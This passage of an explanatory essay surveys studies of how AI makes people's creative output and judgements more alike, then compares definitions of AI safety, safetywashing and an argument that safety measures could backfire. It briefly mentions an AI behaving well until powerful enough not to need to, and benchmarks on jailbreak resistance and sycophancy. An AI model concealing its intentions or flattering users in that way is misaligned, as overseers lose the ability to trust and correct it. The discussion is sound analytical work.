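Later studies have mostly confirmed the convergence. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas from people without AI were all different. This was an extreme example, but variety fell significantly in 37 of the study's 45 comparisons.

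The best overall estimate is smaller. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an increase of 0.33 standard deviations. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small loss of variety, although other things changed over the same period.

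People could also write in the same style and still disagree about important things. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which AI made the style more uniform and less complex but did not change their core content.

### Where the sameness comes from

People's work can converge because one AI model gives many of them the same suggestion, because different models give similar suggestions, or because people accept what a model suggests. Suppose 300 people each ask a model for a charity event idea, the model suggests the same event to 80% of them, and half of those people use the suggestion. Then 120 people hold the same event. If the 300 people are split equally among three models that each usually suggest a different event, only 40 people hold each one. If all three models usually suggest the same event, the number is 120 again,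 even if different companies made them. If only a quarter of the people who receive that suggestion use it, the number falls to 60.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied models without human users. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

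Schaeffer and colleagues think these figures exaggerate the convergence. If different ideas typically score about 0.7, the lower end of the range for different models may only reflect that the models were answering the same request. Some convergence remains, because the pairs of answers Jiang and colleagues compared scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had also said that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues reread answers from 43 of the models and found that 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything related to weaving. Many other metaphors appeared, but each was rare.

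This doesn't show that models are less varied than people, because Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, whose study Dolan also describes, provide a better comparison. They gave the same verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. Individually, the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

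The training that makes models helpful may be part of the cause. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays with a model that either had or hadn't been trained this way. The essays written with the trained model were less varied. The loss of variety can therefore depend on the model, and developers could affect how large it is.

A repetitive model can affect people's work only if they use what it gives them. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who were offered AI wrote stories about 5% more similar to its ideas than writers who weren't. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered experiment with metaphors, found that variety fell mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of the ideas themselves and used AI for later steps, they still benefited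 from being in a varied group.

AI suggestions can also make one group write more like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural subjects with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants write in a more Western style, changing both what they said and how they said it. They also saved the Americans more time, so an Indian writer may give up more of her own style than an American does and benefit less. The experiment used short pieces of writing, so it doesn't show that participants' views or habits changed outside the task.

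### Better individuals, worse groups

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied decisions that, unlike stories and toys, have right answers. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their choices more alike, so they had less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups whose members had AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

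This can happen because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between people. If half a group guesses too high and half too low, the average may be very accurate. If everyone guesses too high for the same reason, adding more people doesn't help.

The formula for pooled judgements given earlier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI reduces each judge's typical error from 10 points to 8 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.3:

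| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one judge | 10 | 8 |
| Correlation between judges' errors | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Number of independent judges that 100 are worth | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Typical error of the average of 100 judges | 3.3 | 4.4 |

With AI, each judge is more accurate, but the average of their judgments is less accurate because their errors are more correlated. The AI would have to reduce each judge's typical error to about 6 to make up for this. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the error of the average with AI can't fall much below 4.4 however many there are.

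With these numbers, groups of up to four do better with AI and groups of five or more do better without it. So a patient who consults two doctors should want both to use AI, while an organisation that averages a hundred forecasts might prefer the forecasters to work without it.

The example depends on invented correlations. We can't estimate real ones from the creative experiments, which measure how similar people's ideas are, not whether people make the same mistakes. Discussion could also help a group that uses AI, but only if someone in the group still knows something the AI doesn't.

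### Restoring variety

Wan and Kalman changed one part of Doshi and Hauser's experiment. They had a model write ideas as ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, instead of giving everyone ideas from the same simple prompt. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for ideas from the original prompt. Stories by writers who were offered the personas' ideas were no more alike than stories by writers without AI.

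The experiment had only 97 stories, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but its results imply 95% intervals that exclude increases as large as the ones Doshi and Hauser found. Wan and Kalman did not give any writers ideas from the original prompt, so different writers or a newer model could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

Simple changes to a prompt can make models' writing more varied in some ways. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the measured variety of the texts rose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers' labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.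 *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained much alike.

Meincke suggests trying five models and starting with human ideas before introducing AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Starting with human ideas looks more reliable, since all five models may tend to produce the same idea. It also fits the metaphor experiment, in which ideas stayed varied when people kept producing them. For judgements, Fügener and colleagues found that personalized AI advice worked well for both individuals and simulated groups. For example, an AI might advise each person only on the cases that person finds hard.

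AI can even increase variety when people keep changing its work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which 879 people and AI agents repeatedly chose, altered and shared stories. According to another version of the paper, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), the AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but became steadily less varied. The networks that mixed people and AI became more varied over repeated rounds and ended with more varied stories than either the AI-only or the human-only networks.

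*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users. Those studies show that AI can reduce variety, but not how much variety would remain if millions of people used different tools in different ways. Remedies that depend on users will probably help few of them, because someone who wants a quick idea is unlikely to write an elaborate prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues note that companies could build varied prompts into their products, and Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models to give more varied answers by default.

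### After the AI is gone

Some evidence suggests that people don't entirely go back to their own ideas when they stop using AI, which could make it slower for a society to restore variety. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks for a week. About half used ChatGPT on the middle five days, and everyone worked without it on the first and last. The ChatGPT group did better while they had it, but their advantage had gone by the last day. A month later, when everyone suggested uses for a sponge without AI, the former ChatGPT users' answers had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. The two groups' averages had been almost the same at the start.

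The students may have remembered and reused the kinds of answer ChatGPT gave, which would be an ordinary effect of seeing examples. A teacher's favourite example might have the same effect, but only in one classroom. The result is also less certain than it looks, because a few students with similar ideas can affect many of the comparisons. Wan and Kalman point out that each idea in this kind of data is compared many times.

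De Rooij and Biskjaer also found some evidence that the effect carries over to later tasks, but they call it preliminary because it comes from few studies. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for years, or that it extends from tasks like listing uses for a sponge to opinions about politics or medicine.

### When agreement hides mistakes

Convergence on a true answer is usually a gain. If AI led every doctor to the right diagnosis, their opinions would vary less, and patients would be better off. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings. If those openings are better, the players lost little. Learning from a machine doesn't have to make people more alike, though. Records from Go show that professionals played more new moves after superhuman programs appeared.

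But people also use agreement as evidence. If ten doctors independently reach the same diagnosis, a patient has good reason to trust it. If all ten asked the same AI, their agreement gives her little more evidence than one answer from the AI would. So convergence removes one way of checking an answer, even when the answer is right.

Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, reports on an opinion paper whose authors argue that chatbots could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. For sameness to stop a society noticing its errors, several things would have to be true together:

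- People share mistaken judgements, not just phrases or story ideas.
- The AI systems they use make the same mistakes, so asking a different one doesn't help.
- Most people accept the answers, including those whose job is to check them.
- Events don't soon expose the mistake. Engineers find out when a bridge falls down, however much they agreed about the design, but bad dietary advice can last for decades.
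- The people who do notice can't persuade the rest.

The experiments give some support to the first and third conditions, but only in small tasks. Jiang and colleagues' results make the second condition plausible but don't establish it, because models that write similar mottos don't necessarily make the same medical errors. The fourth and fifth conditions depend more on the subject and on institutions than on AI.

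People would also have to think almost exactly alike before a mistake escaped everyone. If 10,000 doctors receive the same bad advice, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of spotting the problem, somebody almost certainly will. If only 1,000 doctors still check, and lost skill has reduced each one's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance that anyone notices is about 10%. Convergence is therefore much more dangerous when people also lose skill.

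The doctor who notices also has to convince her colleagues, which is harder if they take their own agreement as evidence that she is wrong. A hospital could make this less likely by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their first opinions would be independent of the AI, and the hospital could investigate cases where several doctors had disagreed with it for the same reason.

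## Which benefits of AI count as safety-relevant

A hospital that has doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's protects patients from mistakes that the doctor and the AI would otherwise share. Whether this counts as AI safety depends on the definition. People in the field use at least four, and many of the benefits described so far would count as safety under some but not others.

### Any harm, or only catastrophe

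In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad test covers work on both biased hiring software and AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Even this test excludes a lot. A project that used AI to find a malaria vaccine would fail, however many lives it saved, because malaria isn't a harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude work that aims to help people flourish, such as research on new forms of political representation. An AI algebra tutor would fail for the same reason, although a change that stopped students copying its answers would pass.

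Others use a severity test, counting only what bears on catastrophic harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Developers apply a similar test in their safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, such as Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons. A chatbot that weakened every student's algebra skills would presumably cross none of these thresholds. A developer could still address that harm under another policy, so its absence from the framework doesn't mean the company considers it unimportant.

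The case for the severity test is that attention is limited and some harms are irreversible. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both appear in their training data. They also argue that a field will do better if it judges every project by how much harm it prevents than if it rules some out in advance. Work on catastrophes will still come first if it prevents the most harm.

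That is true only if people can compare the projects accurately. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that work on existing systems is much easier to assess than work on future ones. A grant committee might therefore keep choosing projects with measurable results and neglect a rare disaster that nobody can measure. The severity test guards against this mistake, but it makes the committee more likely to neglect projects with measurable results.

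### Safer, or just more capable

A third test is whether something improves safety more than capability. Bostrom proposed a similar idea, "differential technological development", in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence which technologies came first. For example, defences against dangerous nanotechnology should arrive before many countries could use it to attack.

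In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to knowledge, under the name "differential intellectual progress". A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished between technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it. All these versions require predicting the effects of a piece of knowledge, which is difficult when the same knowledge helps people make both vaccines and weapons.

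For AI models, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace prediction with measurement. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They worked as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, including mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weights that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. This single score captured about 71% of it.
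3. They ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

| What the safety benchmark covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% and 79% |
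| Hard questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% and 89% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safeguards) | −28% to −43% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −81% to −88% |

General ability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that has an 80% correlation with general ability may measure much the same thing. A company could train a larger model, report that it knows more about ethics, and call this progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied could be misused this way. They conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve on their own, or will make worse.

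This is good advice about where to put extra effort, but a high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless. A chatbot that gives more accurate medical advice is safer for patients, even if the improvement came only from making the model bigger.

The results for supervision are also less damaging than they look. They show that more capable models answer hard questions better, but they don't measure what supervision research studies, which is whether a person can get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a way to test this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert, and the expert then judges whether the supervisor got the model to behave as intended.

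A newer study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the correlations depend heavily on how researchers score a benchmark. The study examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 71% with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model recognised a safe record as safe, the correlation was 16%, down from 85% when they had tested only nine models. They also calculated that a program that called every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models on the benchmark's headline measure.

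### What is in short supply

According to the bottleneck test, a benefit is safety-relevant if it relieves a shortage that is holding back efforts to reduce risk. Suppose a regulator can draft 50 safety rules a year but has the staff to assess only ten. An AI that doubles the rate of assessment would let it assess 20 rules a year, whereas one that doubles the rate of drafting would only lengthen the queue of rules waiting to be assessed.

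Many people think the main shortage is good judgement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, identifies ten speakers who argue that technological knowledge and capability are growing faster than human wisdom, oversight and foresight. This claim is hard to verify because nobody knows how to measure a society's wisdom. It also makes the bottleneck test easy to abuse, since almost anyone can say their product improves judgement.

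In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for building AI tools to relieve this shortage. They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but they expect some uses of AI to reduce that risk. For instance, AI assistants could help leaders make sense of a fast-moving crisis, and automated negotiation could help laboratories and countries reach agreements. They also recommend automating safety research. In a passage that Dougherty (2025) quotes on a mailing list, they argue that safety techniques might keep up with more complex AI if safety research is automated early enough relative to capabilities research.

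Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help groups reason together. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI mediator write statements of common ground for groups discussing British political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. But a group can agree on something false. If too few people can tell when AI is wrong, a tool that gives its reasoning and lets users test it would help more than one that gives only an answer.

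The main objection to these tools is that they would speed up AI development too. Suppose that making advanced AI safe would take ten years at the present pace, and building it would take twelve. Governments would then need two years to put the safety methods into practice, so they would be ready just in time.

| Effect of the reasoning tools | Safety methods ready | Advanced AI built | Time left to adopt the methods |
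|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| Both kinds of research go 50% faster | 6.7 years | 8 years | 1.3 years |
| Safety research goes 50% faster, AI development 20% faster | 6.7 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

If the tools help both kinds of research equally, the safety methods are still ready first, but governments run out of time to act. To avoid this, the tools have to help safety research considerably more than the other kind, unless they also help governments act faster.

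Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to AI progress, so they could speed it up only indirectly. This is convincing for negotiation but less so for a general reasoning assistant, which an AI company could use to choose its next experiment. Even a little help with that choice might matter a lot. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* argues that AI which improves AI research could start a runaway feedback loop, even though training is slow and experiments are expensive.

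Developers can reduce the problem by building tools for jobs that AI companies don't need done. For example, *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests contact-tracing apps that give people individual advice about their exposure to a disease. Such an app could help contain a pandemic and would be of little use to someone designing a language model. But its benefit is much narrower than the general improvement in judgement that makes Forethought's proposal attractive.

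### When safety measures backfire

A more radical objection is that a measure can work exactly as intended and still leave people worse off. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a friend should refuse. Their argument about AI goes as follows:

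1. AI will eventually fail. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They don't apply the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

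The first premise is the obvious one to reject. Suppose the first failure would kill 20,000 people without a safety measure and a million with it. If failure is certain either way, the measure causes 980,000 more deaths. But if it also gives AI a 99% chance of never failing, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, half as many as without it. In this example, the measure is worthwhile if it raises the chance of never failing above 98%.

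Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good. Every safeguard ultimately depends on fallible people and devices. Control also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas a powerful system can do damage without precision. Even if safeguards are as strong as the dangers on average, they will sometimes fall behind, and one such period is enough for a disaster.

Another reply is that the climber may survive a small fall and start climbing again. If developers repair the AI after its first failure and carry on, then without the safety measure 20,000 people die now and possibly a million die later. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They answer that with AI the later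 disasters aren't certain, and an early one might lead people to prevent them.

The argument therefore depends on how people react to a small disaster. In the example, an early failure would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the later one by more than two percentage points. That threshold is low enough to make it hard to avoid the ethical question of whether to allow such failures. A related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggests letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban on advanced AI research. In their reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a distant goal that may never be reached or may not be necessary.

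They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late. A dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to, so there might be no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility afterwards. But Sterri and Skjelbred take the worry about backfiring seriously. They propose using anger about job losses to win a ban instead, though they acknowledge that this means allowing a different kind of harm.

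The backfire argument has little force against measures that limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary measures of this kind only if they encourage faster development, although they doubt that such measures could prevent a final catastrophe. Keeping engineers able to run a power grid by hand, for example, makes an AI failure less harmful without making AI more powerful. A tool for checking AI output is more likely to backfire, because people who trust it may give AI more important work, where mistakes do more harm. The tool might still be worth having, but only if it catches enough mistakes to outweigh that added risk.

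### A word that covers too much

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering definition of safety, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people who discuss AI have stretched the word to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and the end of humanity, and milder harms, such as low mood. On this account, the severity test is no more traditional than the broad one, because the engineers' definition did not include human extinction by a superintelligent machine either.

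Critics complain that the word "safety" has become too vague to be useful. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched the term to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked people to imagine that the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and keep on workers who had been laid off.

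Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether widening the definition of safety is good or bad overall. A wider definition helps people notice how different risks interact, and it can push developers to state which harms they have considered and why the remaining risk is acceptable. But a field that treats everything as a safety issue can't set priorities, and its members have already begun to argue about who belongs in it.

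The most serious kinds of lost competence count as safety problems under an ordinary definition of safety. Safety engineers have long studied how overload, fatigue and distraction impair pilots, and a pilot who can no longer diagnose a fault is a similar problem. A student whose essays have become dull fits that definition much less naturally.

### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five uses of AI.

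| Use of AI | Broad: does it aim to reduce harm from AI? | Severity: does it bear on catastrophic harm? | Differential: does it improve safety more than capability? | Bottleneck: does it relieve a shortage that blocks risk reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics tutor | No | No | No | Only remotely, by training future experts |
| Tool that helps people check AI output | Yes | Yes, where a missed error could be catastrophic | Probably, unless developers mainly use it to train stronger models | Yes, if checking is the shortage |
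| General research acceleration | No | Yes, but it could raise or lower the risk | No | No, if judgement is the shortage |
| Biology teaching | No | Mostly no, but advanced teaching could raise or lower the risk | Depends on the topic | Possibly, where public health staff are scarce |
| Design that preserves users' skills | Yes | Only where people need those skills to prevent or survive a disaster | Probably | Yes, if it preserves the ability to judge AI's work |

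The mathematics tutor has the weakest claim to being safety-relevant, even though tutors like the one in Sierra Leone may do a lot of good. If we counted it on the grounds that a numerate public is harder to deceive and will elect wiser governments, we would have to count nearly every school subject as a safety measure too.

General research acceleration could be worth far more than any of the other benefits, but it doesn't clearly pass any of the tests for safety relevance. It speeds up the development of both vaccines and weapons, and it gives regulators more to assess. A government might still reasonably fund it for the cures, without counting it as a safety benefit.

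Biology teaching is hard to classify because only some of it is dangerous. A course on detecting outbreaks could help defenders more than attackers, but a course on growing viruses might help attackers more. A filter that withheld only the dangerous parts would pass the broad test, although biology teaching itself doesn't.

The two remaining cases have the best claims to being safety-relevant. Whether a design that preserves skills passes the severity test depends on who uses it. Software that makes grid engineers diagnose a fault before showing them the AI's answer could pass, but the same feature in a tourist's translation app would not. The checking tool passes the differential test only if people use it mainly for checking. If developers use its corrections to train a more capable model, presenting that work as safety research is what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

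These labels affect who gets funding. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders, and that people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. A funder using the severity test would support a checking tool for power stations but not one for homework, while a funder using the broad test might support both and would then have to compare them.

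Labels also affect which research is published together and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the same conferences and journals to publish both work on social harms and work on catastrophic ones, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. If governments listen only to experts on catastrophe, they may never hear from researchers who study how students learn.

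A regulator's choice of test can determine which products it scrutinizes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This presumption would cover a model above that threshold that hardly anyone used, but not a smaller one that ten million children used to do their homework.
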